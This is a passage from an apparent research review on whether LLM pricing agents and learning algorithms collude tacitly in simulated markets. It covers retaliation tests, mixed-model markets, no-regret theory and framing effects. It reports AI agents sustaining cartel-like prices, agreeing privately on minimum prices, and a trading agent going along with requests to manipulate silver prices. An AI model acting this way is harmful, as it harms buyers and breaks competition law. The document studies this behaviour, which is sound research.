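price now = a constant + *a* × own last price + *b* × rival's last price

with a separate constant for each firm in each run. If *b* is positive, an agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less. If *a* is positive, the change fades over several periods instead of vanishing at once. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, though without implantation, which would have cost too much.

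| Model and prompt | Own last price (*a*) | Rival's last price (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | 0.83 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 agents charged more and responded more strongly to their rival with the profit prompt than with the undercutting prompt, as one would expect if retaliation held prices up. DeepSeek agents also charged more with the profit prompt, but they responded more strongly to each other with the undercutting prompt, when their average price was below the competitive level.

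The responses are also small. If a rival cuts its price by 0.10 for one period, GPT-4 with the profit prompt charges about 0.010 less in the next period, 0.005 less in the one after, and so on. Under the demand formula, a rival that makes this cut from the monopoly price gains about 0.043 in extra profit and later loses only about 0.010, so the response wouldn't deter the cut.

Even a seller with no interest in punishment would usually respond more strongly than that. When a rival cuts its price, a high price attracts fewer customers, so a seller that cares only about this period's profit will lower its own price too. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a seller in this market lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the rival's cut. Ordinary competition would therefore produce a positive *b*.

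These averages could still hide real punishment. An agent might ignore the small price changes that make up most of a settled run but react sharply to a large cut. The regression can't detect this if large cuts are rare, as they will be if the threat of punishment works.

### Forcing GPT-5.2 to cut its price

Neither test by Fish and colleagues forces an agent to cut its price. The implantation test changes the agent that might be tempted to cut, but doesn't measure what its rival does next. The regression covers only price changes the agents chose to make.

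Tran and Yu filled this gap for GPT-5.2, using the same set-up as Fish and colleagues. They copied a market partway through a run, made one agent in the copy charge 10 per cent less for one period, and compared its rival's next price in the copy and in the original. On average the rival lowered its price by 1.01 times the cut, much more than current profit alone would justify.

If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63 for one period, its profit rises by about 0.04 under the demand formula. If it then returns to 1.81 while its rival charges 1.63, it loses about 0.10, so a rival can make a cut unprofitable by matching it for one period. In the experiment, however, the measured change in the cheating agent's profit was not clearly a gain or a loss. Two copies of a GPT-5.2 market sometimes behave differently even without a forced cut, which adds noise to the comparison.

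This is much better evidence of retaliation than the regression, but retaliation did not reliably lead to collusion. Only two of the eight sessions reached a cartel-like outcome, and the collusion index averaged 0.27.

GPT-5.2 was the only one of the study's nine untrained pricing agents that punished a price cut. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. If two such agents face each other, each may be trying to avoid a price war that the other would never start.

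### Patient and impatient sellers

If agents keep prices high because they expect retaliation, impatient agents should charge less, since retaliation comes later. Keppo and colleagues tested this in the same market with a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Each agent's prompt stated a discount factor of either 0.95, for a patient agent, or 0, for one that cares only about the current period. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The table shows averages over ten runs.

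| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | about 0% |

The pairs with equal patience behaved as theory predicts, since grim trigger can sustain collusion in this market when the discount factor is at least about 0.39. The threshold also explains why Fish and colleagues' instruction to prefer earlier profits had so little effect. They didn't specify how strong the preference should be, and a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers earlier profits but is still patient enough to collude.

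The mixed pair's prices are harder to explain by retaliation, because no threat can deter a seller that gives no weight to future profits. Yet in a typical run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60, and the patient seller wrote that it was avoiding a price war.

A simpler explanation does not involve punishment. An impatient seller charges whatever price earns it the most given its rival's price, and that price rises when the rival charges more. A patient seller can exploit this by keeping its own price high. The demand formula implies that it does best at about 1.64, with the impatient seller then charging about 1.55. Their average would be 8 per cent above the competitive price, close to the 10 per cent that Keppo and colleagues observed. So the patient agent was right that a price cut would bring down its rival's price, but the rival would have cut its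 price to earn more immediately rather than to retaliate.

Keppo and colleagues found the same ordering with GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition. Prices moved in the predicted direction with the stated discount factor, but they weren't the prices a profit-maximising seller would choose. Two patient agents averaged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92, and enough buyers would leave at that price to reduce the collusion index to about 0.14. A patient and an impatient agent averaged 2.00, and this lower price made the sellers better off, with an index of about 0.96 if both charged it. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, although they would have earned far more at the competitive price.

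### A seller that can't see its rival's prices

Keppo and colleagues adapt the incentive condition to imperfect detection. If a rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, the discount factor must be at least

gain from the cut ÷ (gain from the cut + ρ × later loss per round)

Worse detection raises the threshold, which fits the fall from 22 to 7 per cent. But the size of the fall is surprising, because with a discount factor of 0.95, a detection chance of only about 3.5 per cent should be enough to sustain the monopoly price.

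The seller with less data could also have detected price cuts from its own sales, because demand in this market doesn't fluctuate. In a typical run it charged 1.60 throughout, while its better-informed rival tried 1.55 and stayed there. By the demand formula, that cut reduces the other seller's sales by about 9 per cent, which is clearer evidence than Stigler's sellers had. But the agent had no demand formula for interpreting the drop, and it did not respond, so its rival could undercut it at no risk.

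Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, using agents modelled on those of Fish and colleagues. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. So did replacing the full price history with a summary, which suggests that the form of the information matters as well as its content. With full histories and visible prices, 96 to 99 per cent of the agents' notes discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when the agents had summaries and could not see the rival's prices. An agent that rarely considers its rival is unlikely to be avoiding price cuts for fear of retaliation, although the notes are no more reliable a guide to behaviour here than in the other experiments.

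### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues measured every markup against the competitive price for two sellers, but as sellers are added, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises. The last column below corrects for both changes, using the same demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Price reached | Above the two-seller competitive price | Competitive and monopoly prices for that number | Share of the distance between them |
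|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 and 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 and 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 and 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 and 2.10 | 26% |

Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price. Two sellers had covered 73 per cent of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and if three had covered the same share, they would have charged only about 1.83. The wider gap between those prices with three sellers therefore explains little of the price rise from two sellers to three. One possibility is that the three sellers settled on 2.00 because it is an obvious round number, and it happens to be the monopoly price.

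The correction also makes the five-seller market look less competitive. Its prices did not settle within 1,000 periods. The figure of 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the last period, so most sellers were probably charging more. Even 1.51 is about 15 per cent above the competitive price for five sellers.

Impatience can't explain the fall after three sellers, because a discount factor of 0.95 is far higher than grim trigger needs, even with five. The agents had enough reason to keep to a high price if they could agree on one. They seem to have had trouble agreeing, since prices took 208 periods to settle with three sellers and 542 with four. Their explanations also became more defensive in larger markets. With five sellers, they planned to follow any downward trend in prices so that nobody could undercut them.

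More sellers may not always have this effect. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four agents selling identical goods failed several times to raise their prices, then in period 74 all reached the highest allowed price and stayed there to the end. In a run with three agents, prices never settled, repeatedly falling towards the competitive level and recovering. Small differences in the early periods could decide such outcomes, so one run of each isn't enough to tell how the number of sellers matters.

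## High prices without retaliation

Prices can also stay high when nobody punishes sellers for cutting them. Sellers may stop looking for a better price, or what they learn about the market may make a high price look best. Lee provides some of the most detailed evidence, from markets in which four different language models could lead or follow one another.

### Four models in one market

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers in September 2026, with reasoning at its lowest setting: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee prompted each seller to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention undercutting or coordination. Each period, a seller saw the last 20 periods of prices and up to 80 words of its own notes. The sellers could not communicate.

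Lee ran eleven combinations of sellers 20 times each. Each run lasted 200 periods, and Lee scored the last 50. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of the last 50 periods.

| Four sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
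| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

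In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, sellers' prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly price that most buyers left. GPT's negative score therefore doesn't mean that its sellers competed. On average, buyers in the all-GPT and all-Gemini markets did worse than they would have under a monopoly.

Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to score higher than the average of the two matching single-model markets. Those that combined Gemini with Claude scored 0.92, compared with an average of 0.76, and those that combined Gemini with DeepSeek scored 0.73, compared with 0.48. Markets that combined Claude and DeepSeek scored 0.33, below their average of 0.52. None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the influence of any one model is uncertain. The evidence that GPT kept prices moving is much stronger. Prices settled in only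 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them.

### The opening price and the freeze

Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Both prices are above the monopoly level, so sellers could earn more by lowering them. They quickly did, and then almost stopped changing their prices.

The last two columns of the table below show how often a seller lowered its price in the period after a rival first undercut it by at least a cent.

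| Model | Average opening price | Periods with a price change, 2–30 | Periods with a price change, 31–200 | Undercuts answered with a cut, 2–30 | Undercuts answered with a cut, 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 50% | 8% | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 27% | 3% | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 77% | 27% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 40% | 23% | 23% | 30% |

Because the sellers stopped changing their prices so early, the first few dozen periods largely determined what buyers paid for the rest of the run. Gemini adjusted its price as readily as most of the others at first, so it probably raised prices in mixed markets because it started and stopped at the highest price. Lee and Park saw a similar pattern in a market with three sellers, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there for the remaining 280.

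In four of the all-Gemini runs, the sellers never lowered their prices from 3.00. By the demand formula, each earned about 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit of 0.082. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 on its own would have earned about 0.54, or 16 times as much. Yet the agents wrote in their notes that they were in a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. The threat of a return to competition can't explain these prices, because competition would have more than doubled everyone's profit. They look like the spurious collusion that economists found among some Q-learning programs.

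### Why the price leader earns least

When two Gemini sellers shared a market with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The demand formula gives each Gemini seller about 20 per cent of the buyers and each DeepSeek seller 25 per cent. Gemini earns slightly more on each sale, but DeepSeek sells enough more to make a higher profit, about 0.197 per seller compared with 0.167. The difference is a quarter of what a seller gains when a market moves from competition to monopoly.

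Economists had predicted this pattern for price leaders in general. The leader gives up sales to keep the price high, and its followers sell more at almost the same price. In Lee's two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT, whose constant adjustments were badly timed. Gemini therefore earned the least of the three models that usually settled on a price, but only slightly less than Claude, with which it tied in 14 of 20 runs.

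Leading was still much better for Gemini than competing. Its collusion index in the market with DeepSeek was 0.59. DeepSeek's index was 0.87, compared with 0.24 when it faced only copies of itself.

A Gemini seller could have reduced the gap without punishing anyone. Matching DeepSeek's price of 1.79 while the other Gemini seller stayed at 1.85 would have raised its profit by about 12 per cent. Even a seller interested only in the current period would have made that cut, so the fact that neither did suggests that they had stopped adjusting their prices.

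### No punishment, or a lesson already learned

Lee didn't force any seller to cut its price, which leaves two explanations for the high prices. Perhaps nobody was enforcing them, and the sellers missed the chance to earn more by cutting. Or perhaps sellers learned from the responses in the first 30 periods that price cuts were unprofitable, and retaliation became rare because it had deterred further cuts.

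At the all-Claude markets' average price of 1.91, a seller that cut its price to about 1.55 would have earned 50 per cent more for as long as its rivals didn't respond. A seller that expected a response would have had a reason not to cut, and Claude and Gemini did respond to about half of the early undercuts.

Those early price cuts may not have been responses to the undercuts, however, because prices were falling from above the monopoly level, where a seller can profit from a cut whatever its rivals do. Gemini changed its price in 50 per cent of all early periods and cut it after 51 per cent of undercuts, so being undercut seems to have made little difference. Claude is more likely to have taught its rivals not to undercut, because it changed its price in only 27 per cent of early periods but cut it after 54 per cent of undercuts.

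The low response rates after period 30 are also weaker evidence against retaliation than they look. A Claude seller changed its price in only 3 per cent of late periods but cut its price after 18 per cent of undercuts, so an undercut still made a price cut more likely, although part of this difference may arise because undercuts were most common in markets that never settled. Many of the undercuts were probably tiny. Lee found that Claude sellers were within two cents of their rival in the period after 59 per cent of undercuts, so in at least 41 per cent of cases they were that close without having cut their price. At a price of 1.91, a one-cent undercut takes less than 1 per cent of each rival's sales. A seller that ignores it might still respond to a cut of 20 cents.

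The agents' notes do not fit well with the idea that they learned a lesson in the early periods. By period 51 a seller could no longer see any of the first 30 periods, so it could have retained the lesson only through its notes. Claude mentioned price wars in its notes in 4 per cent of periods and DeepSeek in 53 per cent, yet Claude's markets were far more collusive. In the GPT-4 experiments, by contrast, the agents that wrote most about avoiding price wars also charged the highest prices.

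An experiment by Tran and Yu shows that a model trained against a rival that punishes price cuts can keep its prices high even against one that doesn't. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by trial and error against a rival that played tit-for-tat, and it learned to keep its price at the monopoly level. They then paired two copies of the trained model. Both charged twice their cost, slightly more than a monopolist would, and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. When the researchers forced one copy to cut its price by 10 per cent, the other did not respond, and the cut raised the first copy's profit. The results were the same in all three training runs.

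Tran and Yu also trained the model against a rival that kept undercutting it. Pairs of copies trained this way could reach the same price as the other pairs and almost the same profit, but they matched a 10 per cent cut in full. In four of nine training runs, this made the cut unprofitable. An observer could not have distinguished the two kinds of pair by their ordinary prices.

The simpler explanation for Gemini is that punishment was absent, but there is too little evidence to choose between the explanations for Claude. Forcing one seller to make a large price cut at period 100 would show whether the others still punish. To find out whether the early responses mattered, a researcher would have to replace the rivals in the first 30 periods with ones that never respond to a price cut, then check whether the seller undercuts more often later.

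### A seller that cannot threaten anyone

Lee's sellers could see each other's prices, so they could have retaliated. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved that prices can stay high even if one seller ignores its rival completely and the other uses a standard learning program.

The learning program has a property called no regret, which means that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have made by charging the best single price in every round, given the prices its rival actually charged.

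Suppose two sellers with no costs offer identical goods to a buyer who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. If the sellers compete, the price falls almost to zero. A simple version of the argument, given below, assumes that prices can take any value.

1. Seller B picks a price between 0 and 1 at random in every round. Nothing that seller A does can change B's prices, so B can't threaten A.
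2. If A charges *p*, B's price is higher with probability 1 − *p*. A therefore earns *p* × (1 − *p*) on average, which is largest at a price of 0.5, where A earns 0.25.
3. A's program must end up charging about 0.5 in nearly every round, because otherwise it would have regret.
4. B's random price is below 0.5 in half of the rounds. It averages 0.25 in those rounds, so B earns 0.125 per round.
5. The buyer pays 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero.

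B can do better by choosing different probabilities. Suppose it never charges less than about 0.37, and charges more than any higher price *p* with probability 0.37 ÷ *p*. It then charges the maximum of 1 in about 37 per cent of rounds. A can sell every time at 0.37, or 37 per cent of the time at a price just under 1, and earns 0.37 on average either way. If B adjusts the probabilities so that A earns very slightly more at the highest price, A's program will settle there. B then undercuts A in the other 63 per cent of rounds and also earns about 0.37 on average. The buyer pays 0.74 on average, about three-quarters of the monopoly price.

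Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figures by computer for up to 200 possible prices. They proved a weaker result for every no-regret program. If B does at least as well as it would with random prices, both sellers earn some fixed share of the monopoly profit, however finely they can adjust their prices. The share in the proof is only about 1 per cent for B, but they didn't try to make it as large as possible.

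They also proved that neither seller would gain by switching to another program, provided A's program meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. Under this standard, A couldn't have done better by replacing every use of one price with some other price. The high prices therefore don't depend on either seller making a mistake.

If B undercut A in every round, A's program would learn to charge less, and B would lose profit as a result. That prospect could deter B as a threat would, but A would lower its price because a lower price had become more profitable, which is ordinary competition. A rule against programs that punish price cuts would therefore not apply here.

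The result depends on the two sellers using different kinds of program. If both use no-swap-regret programs, prices become competitive, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved the same for many common no-regret programs. But *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that two programs with only the basic no-regret guarantee can in principle sustain high prices, although the standard version in its simulations reached the competitive price.

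In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, the computer scientist Jason Hartline argues that this isn't collusion, because collusion must involve both sellers. He would ban all pricing programs except those with no swap regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that an audit for swap regret would catch the seller that manipulates the other. In the example, B would fail this audit. A nearly always charges just under 1, so B could apparently have earned almost 1 per round, instead of 0.37, by charging slightly less. But A's program would then have learned to cut its price, so B would fail for passing up a profit it could never have kept.

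It may also be hard to justify punishing B. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the paper, told Quanta Magazine that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," and that this has not historically been illegal.

Language models sometimes do something similar without being told to. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw every past price with one that saw only summaries of its own results. The better-informed agent charged a high price, and the other learned how far below it to stay. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win sales, then raised it again, much as B mixes high prices with occasional undercutting.

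### Learners that drift together

Two programs can also push prices up when neither has any information that the other exists. Douglas and colleagues studied bandit programs, which learn only from the average earnings of each of their options. In their version of the dilemma, a seller that undercuts alone earns 1 and its rival earns 0. The payoffs when both price high and when both price low can vary. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.2 for each seller.

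What a program learns depends on how often the two programs happen to choose the same price. If the rival also charges the high price in a share *h* of the rounds in which a seller does, the seller's average profit from the high price is 0.6 × *h*. If the rival also charges the low price in a share *l* of the rounds in which the seller does, the seller's average profit from the low price is 1 − 0.8 × *l*. The table assumes that *h* and *l* are equal.

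| Rounds in which both make the same choice | Average profit from the high price | Average profit from the low price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Undercutting always earns more than charging the high price, whatever the rival charges. But a program that nearly always sets the same price as its rival at the same time rarely gets data on what undercutting alone would earn, so it estimates that the high price is more profitable.

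Douglas and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how the programs experiment. If both keep trying random prices at a constant rate, their experiments rarely coincide and they learn to price low. Other programs, such as the upper confidence bound method (UCB), use no randomness. UCB picks the price with the highest average payoff plus a bonus for prices it has tried less often. Two identical copies that break ties the same way make the same choice in every round, so they always end up at the high price.

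Programs that experiment less over time can settle on either low or high prices. In one common version, both programs usually learn early on that the low price earns more, so they charge it together and its average falls towards 0.2. The high price keeps the average it earned during early experiments, about a quarter of 0.6, or 0.15. Because this is below 0.2, the programs keep charging the low price. If two low prices had earned only 0.1 each, early competition would probably have led both programs to switch to the high price, because its average would have been higher.

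UCB programs can settle on high prices without exact symmetry. When Douglas and colleagues gave two programs different settings, 41 per cent of 73,000 simulations still ended at the high price. When one program started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38 per cent did. Random changes in demand are a bigger obstacle, because they give the two programs different experiences. In a separate simulation with 100 possible prices, UCB charged the maximum when demand was steady and much less when it varied.

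Bichler and colleagues compared seven standard learning programs. Two copies of UCB kept prices 93 per cent of the way from cost to the highest allowed price, while most other pairs became competitive, though some took millions of periods. A seller's choice of learning program can therefore affect prices more than whether the program has access to its rival's prices.

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested whether sellers must keep meeting for high prices to emerge. Their agents set prices using a form of Q-learning, and each either kept the same rival throughout or changed rivals at random. Keeping the same rival raised average profits during training by 27 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. It raised final prices by about as much when agents couldn't see their rival's prices, and so couldn't retaliate,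 as when they could.

Arslan and colleagues suspect that two such programs reinforce each other's high estimates. When one tries a high price, the other earns more at its current price, so both raise their estimates at the same time. This explanation is uncertain, because only about half of the predictions they made from it were in the right direction. The effect of keeping the same rival is much better established, since it appeared in all twenty paired comparisons.

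### Agents that match to the penny

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight AI agents, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion.

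The private agreements are clear evidence of explicit collusion, but identical prices are much weaker evidence of tacit collusion, because ordinary competition also brings sellers of identical goods to the same price, at or just above cost. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were, how many times it ran the game, or what would have happened if one agent had cut its price. Price matching could be effective retaliation if the agents follow cuts as quickly as rises, or it could be a habit that no agent uses to deter others.

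The agents may also have matched prices partly because they were alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running the same model independently gave a branch of their software project the same name. All of Lee's Gemini sellers likewise opened at 3.00 before seeing any rival's price. Copies of one model could therefore start at the same high price without coordinating, and the listings board would help them keep their prices the same. Anthropic could test this by hiding the board, mixing in models from other developers, and forcing one agent to undercut the rest.

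## Whether language models behave alike in dilemma and market framings

Researchers have mostly measured language models' reciprocity in neutrally worded dilemmas and their collusion in simulated markets. The market experiments often change the wording, give the model more moves to choose from, and make it learn its payoffs instead of reading them, all at once. If a model acts differently in a market, any of these changes may be the reason.

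| | Affonso's dilemmas | Fish and colleagues' market |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Neutral, with letters for options | Sellers setting prices |
| Moves | Two | A wide range of prices |
| Payoffs | Stated in the prompt | Learned from past sales and profits |

Fish and colleagues used two prompts to show that wording can matter even within one market. To test whether a model's dilemma score carries over to pricing, researchers would have to change the wording while keeping the moves and payoffs fixed.

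### Changing only the story

In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) compared how three older models played the same games when framed as a business meeting between chief executives and as a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. They read the cooperation rates off charts published by Lorè and Heydari rather than running the models themselves. Lorè and Heydari's models had made 300 single decisions for each game and story.

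Across four games, the friendly story raised cooperation by 30.7 percentage points. This estimate is deliberately low, because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cut the reconstructed differences, which average 44 points, by 30 per cent to see whether the effect would remain. The average also includes easier games, and in one of them GPT-4 cooperated every time under both stories. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of the models almost reversed their behaviour.

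| Model | Cooperation, business meeting | Cooperation, friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% |

These results don't show that business language makes models defect, because neither story is neutral. Telling a model that friends want a compromise comes close to telling it to cooperate. The games also lasted only one round, so nobody could retaliate.

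Newer models seem less sensitive to framing in repeated games. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had four models play ten-round dilemmas with Axelrod's payoffs. One version used standard game-theory terms, a moralised version called the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and a third emphasised the risks of each move. The models generally cooperated most in the moralised version.

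*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a follow-up by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), lets us compare the effect of the story with the effect of layout. The researchers described each agent as a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, and wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The figures below are the largest differences in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other.

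| Model | Changing the story | Changing the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 8 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 per cent of rounds when the prompt was written as a paragraph and in 23 per cent when it was written as a bulleted list. A researcher who compared one dilemma prompt with one pricing prompt could therefore mistake an effect of layout for an effect of the market framing.

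Both papers report average cooperation and payoffs, which don't show how a model responds to a defection. But the researchers recorded every move, including moves against tit-for-tat and random partners, and released their data, so anyone could calculate a reciprocity score for each version.

The description of the other player can also affect cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models cooperated less when the prompt emphasised the players' differences instead of their similarities. A pricing scenario that calls the other player a competitor might also reduce cooperation.

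### The same reciprocity score with more forgiveness

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) comes closest to a full comparison. Nine models played repeated dilemmas and public goods games, either without moral content or in one of three stories. The stories involved business partners who had promised to report their earnings honestly, rival AI companies that could violate users' privacy, and rival manufacturers that could use a cheaper but more harmful formula. In the main experiments, the partner either always cooperated or always defected.

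All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories. Backmann and colleagues also measured how often a model matched its partner's previous move. A model that ignores these partners matches them half the time, so a model's reciprocity score is roughly twice its matching rate minus 1. The table uses this conversion and averages the results over both kinds of game.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral stories | Reciprocity, neutral | Reciprocity, moral stories |
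|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | −0.02 | 0.21 |

Claude's reciprocity score barely changed, but the averages imply that its cooperation with cooperators rose from about 60 to 82 per cent, and its cooperation with defectors from about 8 to 30 per cent.

The difference would matter even more if two copies of the model played each other. Suppose each copy cooperates with probability *p* after its partner cooperates and *q* after its partner defects. Their long-run cooperation rate is then

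*q* ÷ (1 − reciprocity score), where the score is *p* − *q*

At the implied rates, two copies of Claude would cooperate about 16 per cent of the time under neutral wording and 62 per cent in the moral stories. If a story raises *p* and *q* by the same amount, long-run cooperation between copies rises by that amount divided by 1 minus the score. At a score of 0.8, it rises five times as much as *p* or *q*.

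Ye and colleagues observed this kind of amplification in three of their four models. Presenting GPT-5.2's description as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed opponents, but by 75 points against a copy of itself.

The moral stories are a poor substitute for one about pricing. In all three, cooperation was the ethical choice, and in the two with rival firms it protected users or the environment. Sellers who cooperate to keep prices high harm their buyers, so a model that responds to ethical concerns might cooperate less in a pricing story.

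### Agreeing to collude and acting on it

In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) studied how wording affects collusion in a simulated silver market. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, played a trader at Deutsche Bank. Six times in each run, a counterpart at UBS asked it to help move the silver price, using messages adapted from chats in a real antitrust case.

Margolin kept the market and the agent's instructions the same and varied only the wording of UBS's messages. The neutral version of the first request was "Can you help me push silver down?" The loss version added that both banks would be "underwater" if the price stayed up, and the blame version also made the agent responsible for changing that. Other versions emphasised a shared gain or gave the agent credit for one. In one run with the blame version, the agent held no silver when the message arrived, so the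 price could not have been causing it a loss.

The table shows ten runs with each wording, or 60 requests. The last column covers replies on days when the agent could chat but not trade.

| UBS's wording | Traded as asked | Agreed in words when asked | Agreed on chat-only days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Loss | 25% | 33% | 80% |
| Gain | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Blame | 33% | 12% | 69% |
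| Credit | 18% | 8% | 28% |

The agent's replies predicted its trades poorly. With the loss wording, it agreed to 20 requests and traded as asked on 15, but it did both on only two. With the blame wording, it traded as asked 20 times, each time without agreeing in words. Some of these trades could have been coincidences, but in a separate experiment the agent never traded in that direction when UBS made no request.

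Most of the framing effect came from earlier messages. Margolin returned to saved decisions and estimated the probability that the agent would trade as asked. It was 18 per cent with neutral wording throughout, between 25 and 30 per cent when only the latest request was framed, and 41 per cent on average when only the earlier conversation was framed. A one-round experiment could therefore greatly underestimate how much a story affects a repeated game.

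The effect may not extend to other models. Ministral 3 14B went along with 27 per cent of neutral requests and between 13 and 33 per cent of the others. Five runs of each wording showed no clear difference between them. UBS's messages followed a script, so UBS couldn't retaliate if the agent refused. The experiment therefore measured willingness to join a collusive scheme, but not reciprocity.

### Stating the payoffs

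Stating the payoffs in a prompt can also change how models behave. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) created 1,535 scenarios based on AI risks, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario had the structure of a simple game, in which models made one decision. When the prompt gave only the story, without the payoffs, the 15 models cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas.

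Cobben and colleagues found that adding numerical payoffs moved the models towards self-interested play in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, while choices that maximised the players' total payoff fell by 10.6 points. These choices fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and several others, but hardly changed for GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

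When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91 per cent of the dilemmas. But the stories also described harm to people outside the game, so removing them took away a reason to cooperate, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of the payoffs.

A payoff table can also lead a model to treat each round as the only one. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, give an example from the third round of a 30-round dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, calculated that if its partner cooperated with probability *p*, cooperating would earn 3*p* and defecting would earn 4*p* + 1, so it chose to defect. The calculation is right for a single round but leaves out how the partner will respond in later ones.

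Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best move for one round may not produce the highest total score. With this reminder, the gap between Qwen3's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners grew from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous ones. Its cooperation with exploitative partners collapsed with or without the reminder. The same sentence had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

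Pricing prompts often contain a similar reminder. Fish and colleagues, for example, told their agents to maximise long-run profit, as did Lee. A model could therefore reciprocate more in a market than in a dilemma because of the goal it was given, even if the market framing had no effect.

### More ways to retaliate

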